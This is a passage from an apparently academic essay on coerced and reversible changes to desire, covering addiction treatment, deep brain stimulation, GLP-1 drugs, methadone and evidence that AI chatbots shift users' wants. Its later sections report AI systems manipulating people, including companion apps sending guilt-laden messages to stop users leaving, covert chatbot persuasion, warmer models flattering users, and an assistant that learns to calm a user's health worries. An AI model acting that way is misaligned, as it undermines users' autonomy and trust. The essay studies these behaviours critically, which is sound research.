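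These results are a reason to record both legal status and felt pressure, because they measure different things. A patient who feels no coercion because nobody told him he could refuse still had no real choice, while a man who feels forced into treatment by his own shame has not had his rights violated. Felt pressure may be more useful for predicting how treatment will go, but the evidence is mixed. Urbanoski reports that people who enter alcohol treatment for their own reasons drink less often 9 to 12 months after leaving. Yet among offenders in mandated residential treatment, perceived coercion did not predict whether they finished or were rearrested within eight months.

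A patient's reasons can also change during treatment. *Understanding the health and well-being impacts and implementation barriers and facilitators* (France, Hoyle and colleagues, 2025) analysed 25 studies based mainly on interviews with participants and staff. Many participants had agreed to treatment to avoid jail, and some thought that coercion hindered real change. Others saw the court order as an opportunity, and some people in England said they had benefited because they had no choice. Motivation sometimes grew with encouragement from court staff or early success in cutting down.

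A participant who now says he wants to be sober for his own sake may mean it, but he also knows that the judge hopes to hear it. Researchers could learn more by asking him again, in confidence, after the court's supervision ends, when his answer can no longer send him to jail.

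## Reversibility as a test

A naltrexone injection lasts about a month even if the patient regrets it, while a patient with electrodes in her brain can ask a doctor to turn off the current the same day. Many people think this makes the electrodes easier to justify. Reversibility seems the most practical of the three tests because a doctor can observe what happens when treatment stops without judging whether the patient's approval is authentic, although that approval still matters to the test.

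### The dispute over deep brain stimulation

Surgeons can treat severe obsessive-compulsive disorder by destroying a small area of brain tissue. Doctors often prefer deep brain stimulation (DBS) because they consider it reversible. In *No going back?*, Pugh (2019) divides this argument into a descriptive claim, that the effects of DBS are reversible, and an evaluative claim, that this reversibility makes DBS morally preferable to destroying tissue, other things being equal.

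Stahl, Cabrera and Gibb (2017), in *Should DBS for Psychiatric Disorders be Considered a Form of Psychosurgery?*, dispute the descriptive claim that deep brain stimulation (DBS) is reversible, because inserting an electrode can permanently damage the brain. They want American state laws on psychosurgery (brain surgery intended to treat psychiatric conditions) to cover psychiatric DBS. California's law, which they recommend as a model, forbids psychosurgery on anyone who can't give informed consent, even if a guardian agrees.

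Pugh accepts that DBS isn't wholly reversible. Post-mortem studies have found small scars around the electrodes, and two patients developed epilepsy after DBS for chronic pain. Some people with dystonia, a movement disorder, kept part of the benefit when stimulation stopped after more than four and a half years, perhaps because their brains had reorganised.

Pugh replies that few treatments would pass such a strict standard. Minor surgery leaves a permanent scar, but nobody considers that as serious as an amputation. Stahl and colleagues would have to show that the lasting effects of DBS matter as much as those of deliberately destroying tissue. Pugh sees little sign of this in the many patients who have had DBS for movement disorders, though he admits that long-term evidence is lacking.

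He also distinguishes two senses of "reversible". A change is reversible in the weaker sense if it isn't permanent, and in the stronger sense, which he calls "full-blooded", if someone also has some control over when it ends. A cold is reversible only in the weaker sense, because it goes away when the immune system has dealt with it. Some effects of inserting an electrode also fade on their own. The effects that depend on the current are reversible in the stronger sense, at least in the short term.

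This answers the argument from tissue damage, but Stahl and colleagues base their case more on the purpose of the surgery. The definition they favour counts an electrode for depression as psychosurgery, but not one for Parkinson's disease, however much tissue each damages. So a perfectly reversible device for changing people's feelings would still need the safeguards.

The manufacturer of a deep brain stimulation (DBS) device ended BROADEN, a trial of DBS for depression, early after an analysis put its chance of success at no more than 17.2 per cent. Some participants said that nobody had told them, and some struggled to find a doctor willing to take over their care. Patients in that position have very little control over their treatment, even though it is reversible in principle.

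Pugh's evaluative claim is weaker if one considers only well-being, because although a permanent harm is worse than a temporary one, a permanent cure is better than one that depends on maintaining a device. He puts more weight on autonomy. A patient who accepts a one-in-twenty risk of a side effect might have refused if she had known she would be the one to get it, and with DBS she can still act on that preference. She can also find out what the changed state is like before committing to it, which partly solves L. A. Paul's problem about transformative experiences. The Dutch man who chose to live with mania had experienced life with the stimulation on and off, and he learned more from that than he could have from any consent form.

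### Four questions in one word

Calling a change reversible can mean that someone can stop the intervention, that the earlier state then returns, that the return involves little difficulty or harm, or that the changed person would still want to go back. The same treatment can be reversible in some of these senses and not in others.

Even the first depends on who controls the device. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues (2020) interviewed 23 researchers, nearly all working on devices that monitor brain activity and adjust the current automatically. One said that patients could turn a device on or off but not adjust it, which he or she thought wise because people might overuse stimulation of the reward system. Others worried that patients wouldn't notice the automatic changes. A patient can't decide to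 reverse a change she hasn't noticed, as Claire's years of unexplained urges showed. One researcher suggested that the device could alert the patient before adjusting itself and let her overrule it.

### Stopping a weight-loss drug

About half of people who take GLP-1 drugs for obesity stop within a year, according to estimates cited in *Weight regain after cessation of medication for weight management* (West, Scragg and colleagues, 2026). The best evidence on what happens after people stop comes from trials that give everyone the drug and then randomly switch some of them to a placebo.

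*Beyond efficacy*, a review published in September 2026, describes one such trial, SURMOUNT-4. It enrolled 670 adults who had lost an average of 20.9 per cent of their weight in 36 weeks on tirzepatide, which acts on the receptors for GLP-1 and a second gut hormone. Over the next year, those who stayed on tirzepatide lost another 5.5 per cent, while those who switched to placebo gained 14 per cent. At these average rates, someone who began at 100 kg and switched to placebo would have dropped to 79 kg and then returned to about 90 kg, regaining just over half of the loss.

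In STEP 4, a similar trial of semaglutide, participants switched to placebo gained 6.9 per cent in weight over 48 weeks, while those who stayed on the drug lost a further 7.9 per cent. *Weight Regain After Discontinuation of GLP-1 and GIP/GLP-1 Receptor Agonists* (Marchetti, Campisano and colleagues, 2026) rates both trials as having a low risk of bias, so stopping the drug very probably caused the regain.

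It is less clear whether all the weight comes back. West and colleagues pooled 37 studies and estimated that people regain about 0.8 kg a month after semaglutide or tirzepatide, which would return them to their starting weight in a year and a half. Budini, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory of weight regain after cessation of GLP-1 receptor agonists*, fitted a curve to six large trials:

R = 75.3 × (1 − e^(−0.0302t)),

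where R is the percentage of the lost weight that people have regained t weeks after stopping. On this curve they regain 60 per cent in the first year and level off at about 75 per cent.

For someone who had lost 14.7 kg, the average for the newer drugs in West's review, the two estimates of regain at one year are close, at 9.9 kg for West's and 8.8 kg for Budini's. At 18 months, that person would be back at their starting weight by West's estimate but still 4.7 kg lighter by Budini's. Very few studies followed anyone for more than a year, so the disagreement is mostly about how to extrapolate beyond the data.

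Weight is also only an indirect measure of desire. Marchetti and colleagues point out that stopping the drug removes its effect on appetite. Losing weight by any method can also lower leptin and raise ghrelin, hormonal changes that favour regaining it. A woman who stops at 79 kg might therefore be hungrier than she was at 100 kg until her appetite settled. The withdrawal studies generally didn't measure these hormones, so this is only a plausible explanation of the regain.

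The reduction in appetite may weaken even while people are still taking the drug. In interviews reported in *Changes in Eating Behaviour During Treatment With Obesity Medications*, some people on longer treatment noticed their food noise gradually returning, though it was less intrusive than before.

As people regain weight, their blood pressure, blood sugar and cholesterol also move back towards their old levels. The regain is about 0.3 kg a month faster than after diet and exercise programmes. Dimitrios Koutoukidis, senior author of West's review, suggests in Oxford Health BRC's *Stopping weight loss drugs linked to faster regain than ending diet programmes* that this is because people on the drugs never had to practise eating differently. That may be part of the reason, but appetite also returns when people stop the drugs, whereas dieters never had theirs suppressed.

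Exercising during treatment may make stopping easier. In one trial, a year after both treatments ended, people who had combined liraglutide, an older GLP-1 drug, with supervised exercise had kept off 5.1 kg more than those who had taken liraglutide alone. Many participants had dropped out by then, so the estimate is uncertain.

### Leaving methadone

The recommended way to stop taking methadone is to taper the dose. *Methadone Withdrawal-Induced Psychosis* gives the standard reduction as 5 to 10 per cent every week, fortnight or month. Hyatt and Lobmaier's figure of five to ten days of withdrawal seems too low for people who have taken methadone for years. *Leaving the Norwegian opioid maintenance treatment program* (Nesvåg, Bergqvist and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 24 people who had left or were trying to leave methadone or buprenorphine. Many described sleeping badly and feeling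 ill long afterwards.

One participant went from 85 mg of methadone to 25 mg in six weeks with little trouble, then became frightened and stayed at 25 mg for eight or nine months. The last small doses were often the hardest to give up. Another participant had expected difficulty but was shocked by how strongly the old craving returned, and said that if someone had put heroin on the table, "I would have taken it straight away."

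Most people who leave treatment go back to drugs. Nesvåg and colleagues cite studies in which only 5 to 18 per cent of patients who left stayed drug-free. But at one Norwegian hospital, 19 of the 103 patients who left over ten years did so because they considered their treatment complete, and all 19 were still drug-free two years later, compared with almost none of the other 84. The 19 had presumably recovered furthest before they left, so their success doesn't mean that the others would have done as well with a better plan.

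How a medicine is delivered may also affect how reversible its effects are. Hayes, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing withdrawal from long-acting injectable buprenorphine*, followed 15 people in a residential programme after their last monthly injection. Their withdrawal scores peaked at an average of 4.8 on a 48-point scale, just below the threshold for mild withdrawal. The study had no usable comparison group and excluded ten people who left within four weeks, two of them because they wanted to stay on buprenorphine. If the result holds up, the injection is harder to reverse quickly than a daily tablet but easier to stop for good, because the drug leaves the body slowly regardless of what the patient wants.

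The greatest danger comes from lost tolerance, as it does after naltrexone treatment or prison. Methadone keeps the body used to opioids, but after someone stops taking it, a dose of heroin they once took routinely can stop their breathing. *Non-fatal overdose risk during and after opioid agonist treatment*, a study of primary care records, found 104 non-fatal overdoses per 100 person-years in the first four weeks after treatment ended, compared with 9.6 among people who had been in treatment for more than four weeks. At those rates, 100 people would have about eight overdoses in the four weeks after leaving treatment and fewer than one during four weeks of established treatment.

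Lost tolerance can't explain all of that difference, because some people have already started using heroin again when they stop treatment. In *Methadone vs Buprenorphine-Naloxone in Opioid Overdose Survivors*, about 1 per cent of those who stopped had an overdose between the second and fifth day after their last dose, probably too soon to have lost most of their tolerance. *Retention in Opioid Agonist Therapy Among First Nations People* found evidence of a taper in only 5.1 per cent of methadone discontinuations in Ontario. The high overdose rate therefore applies to the way people usually leave treatment, without a taper, and a planned exit may be much safer.

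Methadone also makes it hard to say what "the earlier state" is. A patient who wants to stop taking it may hope to return to how he was before heroin. But stopping can bring back his craving without the tolerance that used to protect him from overdose, leaving him in more danger than when he started treatment.

### Will the changed person want to go back?

Reversibility limits the harm from a mistake only for people who can recognise the mistake and endure undoing it. Suppose a treatment that people can stop turns out badly for 20 of every 100. If the treatment has also made ten of those 20 content with the result, and two of the other ten can't face withdrawal, only eight will go back. The other 12 will remain in a state that is bad for them, compared with all 20 if the treatment were permanent.

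The fourth question therefore raises the issue of endorsement again. Mele's Beth would refuse a pill that restored her old values, because she now judges the pill by the values the brainwashers gave her. Patients with dopamine dysregulation syndrome could take less of their Parkinson's medication, but they crave more of it. In both cases the change is reversible in Pugh's stronger sense, but the person who could reverse it doesn't want to. That may be because the change suits them, or because it has removed the objection they would otherwise have had.

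Pugh's proposal that patients compare the two states helps most when the treatment's effects stop quickly and the patient can think clearly without it, as the Dutch man could. Stopping can also distort judgement. The person who would have taken heroin straight away was answering during a taper, and someone who has just come off semaglutide may be deciding about it while unusually hungry. It would be fairer to ask patients after withdrawal has passed and, if a break is safe, to agree before treatment starts on a date for a trial period without it. If a patient wants the treatment both on it and off it, her approval can't be merely a product of the drug. If she prefers whichever state she is in, switching between them won't help her choose.

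### Imposed but reversible, welcome but permanent

Reversibility can even make a change easier to impose. Pugh, Aziz and colleagues (2019) explain in *Deep brain stimulation and revising the Mental Health Act* that in a psychiatric emergency, English law then let doctors give an irreversible and hazardous treatment without consent only to save the patient's life. They could also give a reversible treatment to prevent a serious deterioration, and a reversible, non-hazardous one to stop the patient from behaving violently.

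If Parliament simply added DBS to the existing rules for psychosurgery, doctors might be able to switch on a patient's already implanted device against her will to control her behaviour. She could have it switched off later, but until then she would have feelings that someone else had chosen. Pugh and colleagues want to rule this out. They also recommend a stricter capacity test for DBS than for surgery that destroys tissue, partly because a patient's values may shift during years of treatment.

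A permanent change can be welcome if the person wanted it beforehand and understood that it would last. *Why Has Deep Brain Stimulation Had So Little Impact in Psychiatry?* cites a meta-analysis in which DBS and tissue-destroying surgery were equally effective for treatment-resistant OCD. A patient might reasonably choose the tissue-destroying surgery to avoid further operations and a lifetime of adjustments. Adrian's compulsions came back at once when doctors tried other settings, so for him reversibility was also a risk.

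Some patients, like people who write Ulysses contracts, want a change because they couldn't undo it in a weak moment. Reversibility in Pugh's stronger sense gives the patient control, but it is not a way to decide which of the patient's conflicting wishes should prevail.

### Control or dependence

A person can need a treatment for life without losing control. Someone who needs glasses every day can do more with them, and taking them off leaves her no worse off than before she had them. GLP-1 drugs seem fairly similar, since people who stop mostly just lose the benefit, though a period of extra hunger after stopping would make the comparison less exact. Methadone is less like glasses because stopping it can leave a patient worse off, at least for a while, than if he had never started. But he was usually already dependent on heroin, and methadone lets him live with that dependence more safely.

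Many patients nevertheless feel unfree. Those who spoke to Nesvåg and colleagues said the programme let them study and look after their children, but described a "longing for freedom" from it. One was tired of going to the pharmacy every day, even on Sundays, and wanted to be able to visit a son at short notice. Six of the 24 had settled on a very small dose, which may have given them much of the freedom they wanted. Some of the complaints are about the rules for collecting methadone, which a clinic could relax without changing the drug. Other people object to the drug itself. *Factors associated with the percentage of individuals who initiate and discontinue naltrexone* lists a wish to be "opioid-free" among the common reasons for not wanting drugs like methadone, and easier collection wouldn't satisfy that wish.

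A patient's control also depends on whether other people can end the treatment. Budini and colleagues note that official British guidance limits semaglutide for weight loss to two years. A woman who is glad of her smaller appetite may therefore find her old appetite returning on a date she didn't choose. She will then want food more than she wishes to because of someone else's decision, so reversing a change she endorses can impose another on her. Withdrawing a drug is still different from secretly giving her one, and a health service may have to spend the money elsewhere.

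## Evidence that AI systems shift what users want

Baclofen and semaglutide change desires by acting on receptors. A chatbot or a social media feed can reach people only through what they see and hear, so its influence is indirect by Leuenberger's definition. But an indirect influence can change desires without any reasoning, as when the smell of frying onions makes someone hungry.

### Four routes to a new desire

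The AI systems behind social media feeds select which posts and videos each person sees. A man who watches one video about motorbikes may get fifty more, and he may eventually want a motorbike. As with a drug, nobody has given him a reason to want one, and he may not notice what is changing him. Unlike someone on a drug, he can judge each video or scroll past it, but he can't easily judge the selection because he never sees what the system left out.

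Apps also reward people for coming back, with notifications, daily streaks and the chance of something new at each visit. Of the ways apps can change what users want, this is the most like a drug, because a reward can strengthen a habit whether or not the user thinks the habit is worth having.

People can also form a bond with a chatbot. We usually want to see a friend again partly because the friend cares about us. A user who thinks a chatbot cares about him has a similar reason to return, but his belief may be false. A bond can therefore change his desires partly through his beliefs, whereas pramipexole can create an urge without any new beliefs.

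Of the ways AI systems can shift what users want, persuasion is the least like a drug, because it gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, and a drug such as naltrexone doesn't. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) uses this feature to distinguish persuasion from manipulation, which deceives people. A chatbot with a hidden purpose falls between the two, since a user can inspect its arguments but not the purpose behind them.

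### Habits of use

In *Digital addiction* (2026), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song return to an experiment they ran in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults. For three weeks, they paid some participants $2.50 for each hour cut from their use of social media and web browsers. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. Six weeks after the payments ended, these participants were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the comparison group. Using the apps less for a while seems to have weakened the habit slightly, which suggests that ordinary use helps to maintain it. The experiment can't separate the effect of the feeds from other things that draw people to these apps, such as their friends.

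*The Cost of Captured Attention* describes a newer experiment that varied an app's design. Features meant to influence behaviour roughly doubled the time people spent on the app. Users who could see and adjust these features spent an intermediate amount of time, about six minutes a day, and their use declined faster during the study. Users who had the features but no control over them used the app most and were willing to pay the least for it. This looks a little like wanting without liking, although willingness to pay is only a rough guide to pleasure.

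### A chatbot's warmth as a dose

The most informative experiment on bonds between people and AI is reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). Kirk, Davidson and colleagues varied how strongly a chatbot behaved as if it wanted a relationship with the user, much as a drug trial varies a dose. A relationship-seeking reply might include humour, simulated emotion, claims of personal experience or signs of investment in the user.

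To control this trait, they used a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal values while it produces a reply. They trained the vector on pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. If h stands for the model's values at one layer of the network and v for the vector, the model continues its calculation with

h + λv.

A positive λ makes the replies warmer and a negative one makes them colder. Kirk and colleagues tested five values of λ (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1) with Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. In a preliminary test, 297 people found that the replies became steadily warmer as λ rose, with little loss of coherence. Steering also held up better than written instructions when users asked the chatbot to change its manner. The warmer versions also agreed with users more and flattered them more, which complicates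 the results.

The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census by age, gender and ethnicity. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one strength and asked them to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal topics, and the other half British policy. Half had a chatbot that could access summaries of earlier conversations, which made little difference to most results. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

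People found the chatbot most engaging, became most attached to it and thought they were most likely to seek AI companionship when its warmth was set to about λ = 0.5. All three measures were lower at full strength, which Kirk and colleagues compare to the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. They also scored the warmth of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The median model from 2025 scored about λ = 0.28, so making it somewhat warmer would move it closer to the level where the three measures peaked.

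At the end of the month, participants rated how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future, from 0 ("never") to 100 ("certainly"). After adjustment for their initial answers, people who had used the warm versions scored 5.83 points higher than those who had used the cold ones. In the single-session study the difference was only 1.29 points, small enough to be due to chance, so repeated use seems to have mattered. But part of the 5.83-point difference may have arisen because the cold versions put people off.

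Some of this change may also have been a change in what people believed. The warm versions moved people 14.5 points towards seeing the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool, and raised their belief that AI is actually conscious by 4.9 points. The experiment doesn't show whether people would still want AI companionship if they decided chatbots feel nothing.

### Did enjoyment and attachment move apart?

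Kirk and colleagues designed the trial to test whether liking would fall while wanting grew, as Robinson and Berridge think happens in addiction. Participants rated how likeable and engaging each conversation was, which measured liking. To measure wanting, the researchers used what they call separation distress: each week, participants rated how much they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over.

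In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. About half of that narrowing came from higher ratings of the cold versions. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session, or roughly 3 points over the month. Separation distress was 6.04 points higher with the warm versions. It rose in every group, slightly faster with the warm versions.

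Enjoyment and attachment did diverge on average, but the evidence for growing dependence is weaker than it first appears. Sadness rose mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. Someone can feel sad on the last day of an evening class she had begun to find dull without being dependent on it. The trial also measured a feeling that people were aware of, whereas wanting in Robinson and Berridge's sense can go unnoticed. Participants were earning £12 an hour, so their attendance is weak evidence of how strongly they were drawn to the chatbot.

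In one behavioural measure, participants could either finish immediately at the end or spend extra, unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot. In all, 44 per cent said goodbye. People were about twice as likely to do so after a month as after a single session, though the researchers hadn't randomly assigned them to the two studies. Goodbye rates did not differ significantly overall between the warm and cold versions, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest one.

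Kirk and colleagues also grouped people by whether their ratings rose or fell. For 23 per cent, liking fell while sadness rose, which the researchers call a signal of dependency. They estimate that one extra person shows this pattern for every 23 who use a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, a difference of about four percentage points. Most of the 23 per cent would therefore probably have shown the pattern with either kind. The extra risk roughly doubled when warm chatbots discussing emotional topics were compared with cold ones discussing politics.

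Sorting people by whether their score rose or fell is also sensitive to random variation. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Over sessions spanning up to two weeks, people changed their answer to the same question 6 to 20 per cent of the time, even though nobody was trying to influence them. Such variation largely cancels out when large groups are compared, but it can easily turn a slight fall in one person's score into a slight rise.

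The month of conversations had no detectable effect on emotional or social health, whether the chatbot was warm or cold. Right after a conversation, the warm versions improved people's mood more than the cold ones did, but this benefit shrank over the month. Participants mostly seem to have lost a few minutes a day, which is far less serious than the damage drinking can do to someone's life. Their chatbot was also much weaker than current ones, and they hadn't chosen it, so people who seek out a companion may respond more strongly.

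### Attachment to AI companions

AI companions, such as Replika and Character.AI, are chatbots built for lasting emotional relationships. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) argues that psychologists should treat these relationships as attachments, like those people form with parents or partners. Users try to stay close to the companion, turn to it for comfort and suffer when they lose it. In one survey, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member.

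Software changes have provided natural experiments in how users respond to loss. When Replika's makers removed erotic roleplay, users' Reddit posts became sadder and more often described a total loss of the companion's personality. Posts after OpenAI replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5 were also negative, but showed less of this grief. In another study, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they used, though less than a pet. Such grief is evidence of a strong bond, but not necessarily an unwelcome one, since people also grieve for pets they are glad they had.

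An audit of five major companion apps found that all of them used emotionally manipulative messages when users tried to end a conversation, such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" These messages kept people talking longer. De Freitas thinks they work by making users feel responsible for a companion that seems distressed. A user who stays for that reason may want to leave as much as he did before, just as a person who avoids alcohol because disulfiram would make him sick may still want to drink.

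Part of the bond may also come from the users themselves. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, surveyed 303 people who already had AI companions, then had 110 of them talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. By the third week, participants' views of this chatbot were converging on their views of their own companions. This suggests that someone who gives up one app could quickly form a similar bond with another. The participants were already inclined to form such relationships, though, so the result may not apply to other people.

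There is little evidence over longer periods. De Freitas discusses a four-week randomised trial and a 12-month panel survey that raised the worry that AI companions replace human contact. Neither included a comparison group without AI, so they can't show how people's social lives would have changed without it. Another experiment found that daily texting with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a chatbot, but the human pairs had first met briefly in person.

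### Changed opinions are not cravings

The largest measured effects of AI on people's minds come from persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with champion debaters and professional canvassers across 18,978 conversations. AI was reliably more persuasive, apparently because it supplied more information faster. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

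These people were in conversations designed to persuade them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in ordinary use. The researchers built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks, they randomly chose some participants whose chatbot would spend the next eight weeks covertly arguing against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

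The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, and the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The 1-point change was too small to distinguish from zero, though a scale combining three questions showed a very small shift. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the advantage of open persuasion, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards. In a side experiment, people discussed social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably. Their views of social media became more favourable, and about 60 per cent of the effect remained three weeks later.

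Covert persuasion failed partly because it rarely happened. Basic income came up in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy, and four in ten participants never encountered the arguments. But participants whose conversations gave the chatbot more chances to raise the subject weren't persuaded more, so brief remarks in conversations about something else may have little effect. Participants also rated the chatbot as more biased than the comparison group did, and were less willing to keep using it. Companies have a commercial reason to avoid losing users this way, whereas moderate warmth made Kirk's chatbot more engaging.

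These results don't show how easily AI can create a craving. Someone persuaded to support basic income has changed her mind about a policy, but she doesn't crave it or suffer withdrawal when nobody mentions it. Even the donations may have come from an existing wish to help children and new information about how to do it. The 1-point result is therefore no reason to think that companion apps are harmless, nor is the 21-point result evidence that one conversation could make a person dependent.

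Corrections can also reverse a change in belief. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI shifted belief in whichever direction it argued, so people who can inspect an argument may still not see through it. Later corrections reversed the increase in belief. A correction might do much less for someone who misses her AI companion, because she already knows it is software.

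### Do users endorse their own use?

Many people want to use social media less. In the 2020 experiment, about 40 per cent of participants said they would ideally cut their phone use by more than a fifth, while 42 per cent wanted no change. Allcott and colleagues also gave some participants a tool for setting daily limits on each app, starting the next day. The tool was optional, but 89 per cent used it, and average app use in the group fell by 22 minutes a day. People were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks.

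Paying for a limit on oneself is better evidence than a complaint. Such a limit resembles a very mild Ulysses contract, and far more people accepted it than the smokers' savings account in the Philippines, surely in part because these limits cost little. The researchers also guided participants through setting the limits, and expect that the tool would have had less effect without this help.

Allcott and colleagues estimate that people would use social media 31 per cent less if they had no self-control problems. But these problems account for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 per cent of participants, and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. Someone who wants to use an app less may still be glad to have it.

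AI can shift people in this direction too. *Evaluating Behavioral Interventions at Scale with AI* (Chopra, Haaland and colleagues, 2026) used an AI interviewer to talk to social media users in an experiment with 2,719 people. Both direct advice and motivational interviewing, in which people work out their own reasons for changing, increased users' motivation to change their social media use. This is close to producing a second-order desire. The desire may be welcome, but it also means that an AI could have produced a user's wish to cut down.

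The evidence about chatbots is less direct. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has studied conversations that might lead users to act against their own values. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used AI to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions to Claude. In some, Claude wrote romantic messages that users apparently sent word for word. Severe cases of each kind made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

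The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of these problems got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average when users had apparently acted against their own values on the chatbot's advice or judgement. Some users who had sent messages written by Claude said things like "it wasn't me". But the share was above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs.

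This fits the idea that approval depends on when people give it. A user may like a message when Claude writes it and regret it after his girlfriend replies. However, the researchers used regret as one sign that people had acted against their values, so the method partly explains the low ratings in that group. Few users rate conversations, and those with regrets may never come back to say so. Some users may really want to leave decisions to someone else, a possibility that Sharma and colleagues accept. A user who gives a thumbs up liked the conversation, but he may not want to become someone who asks a chatbot what to text.

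Some of the most dependent users kept returning after saying they meant to act independently. They sound more like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, but the researchers could see only single conversations, so they don't know what these users did afterward.

### The dispute over "AI addiction"

Some users describe themselves as addicted. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) distinguishes addiction to escapist roleplay, to artificial companions and to endless questions and answers. One Reddit user began using a companion app while isolated at work. After leaving the job, the user repeatedly deleted the app, reinstalled it when the urge returned and felt guilty each time. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) found similar cycles in teenagers' accounts of using Character.AI. In about 11 per cent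 of these accounts, the writer asked for advice on quitting.

Supporters of the label can also point out that an addiction need not involve a substance. The DSM-5, the main American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, includes gambling disorder. Economists define addiction by two measurable things, habit formation and self-control problems, and Allcott and colleagues found both in social media use. In March 2026, Meta and Google were held liable in *K.G.M. v. Meta* for deliberately designing addictive platforms.

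However, the DSM-5 doesn't recognise social media addiction, and researchers disagree about how to define it. A court's finding about a product's design doesn't establish that its users have a disorder. People who post about quitting are probably not typical, and their posts can't show how common the problem is. Checklists can make it look extremely common, and one that flags most people is little help in finding those who need treatment. In the 2020 experiment, 84 per cent of participants often or always showed at least one sign of "moderate addiction", a category that included using a phone longer than intended.

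Kirk and colleagues note further differences from drugs. The highest level of warmth put people off, and the average user gained nothing from the month but wasn't clearly harmed. They think heavy use may harm people mainly by displacing sleep, exercise or time with friends. They also accept that some vulnerable users may be seriously harmed, which an average would hide.

"Addiction" seems a fair description of someone who keeps failing to give up an app that is damaging his life, but not of everyone who uses a chatbot daily. Using the word also risks, as Charland's argument did, settling by definition whether people can control what they do. A teenager who has deleted and reinstalled Character.AI six times and a widower who looks forward to talking to Replika every evening might get the same score for frequent use, but only the teenager has shown that he wants to stop.

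### Asking users what they want to want

Kirk's trial took its final measurements from the month-long group on the last day of access. Researchers would learn more by asking the same people again a month and a year later, to see whether they had forgotten the chatbot or found a replacement. If the sadness passed within a week, it was probably an ordinary reaction to an ending, but there would be a much stronger case that the experiment had changed people's desires if they were still looking for something similar a year later.

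These experiments also don't directly measure second-order volitions. The limits people set on their own social media use come closest, but they show what people want to do, not whether they want the desire to go away. For example, someone could limit herself to an hour a day with an AI companion because she values that time.

Before anyone used the chatbot, Kirk and colleagues asked participants what an ideal AI would be like and whether relationships between people and AI were acceptable. Judging by these answers, 44 per cent of participants across the two studies were sceptics. If a sceptic finished the month intending to seek AI companionship, her intention conflicted with her earlier attitude. Researchers could follow up by asking her whether she was pleased to have changed her mind or wished the desire would go away, and ask again after some months without the chatbot.

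## Endorsement as a criterion for AI systems

If a company's chatbot turned a sceptic into someone who wants an AI companion, the company would have to choose whether to serve her original attitude or her current one. Developers make this kind of choice, perhaps without realising it, whenever they decide which human judgements to train a system on and when to collect them.

### Rewards that change during the task

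Engineers usually describe an AI agent's task as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. Training is a search for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score. If engineers use the reward function to represent what a person wants, they are assuming that her wants stay the same throughout the task.

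Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Their dynamic-reward model, or DR-MDP, keeps the states and actions and adds a set of cognitive states the person might be in. A cognitive state, written θ, covers anything that affects how she judges the AI's actions, including her preferences, beliefs and mood. Each θ has its own reward function. The transition probabilities describe how an action changes θ as well as the world, so an action can alter both what happens to the person and how she scores it.

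In one of their examples, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. She later asks it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn to soothe her worries about her health, because that satisfies her more than constant encouragement to eat well. Alice would end up content, but she might have been horrified by this outcome when she gave the first instruction.

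In an ordinary decision process, the optimal policy has the highest expected total reward. In the dynamic-reward model, the same step can have a different reward under each θ, and there may be no policy that is best under all of them. Carroll and colleagues call such cases normatively ambiguous. Including θ in the state of the world doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the designer still has to decide whether to score Tuesday's action by what Alice wants on Tuesday, wanted on Monday or will want on Friday.

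### Bob and the conspiracy theories

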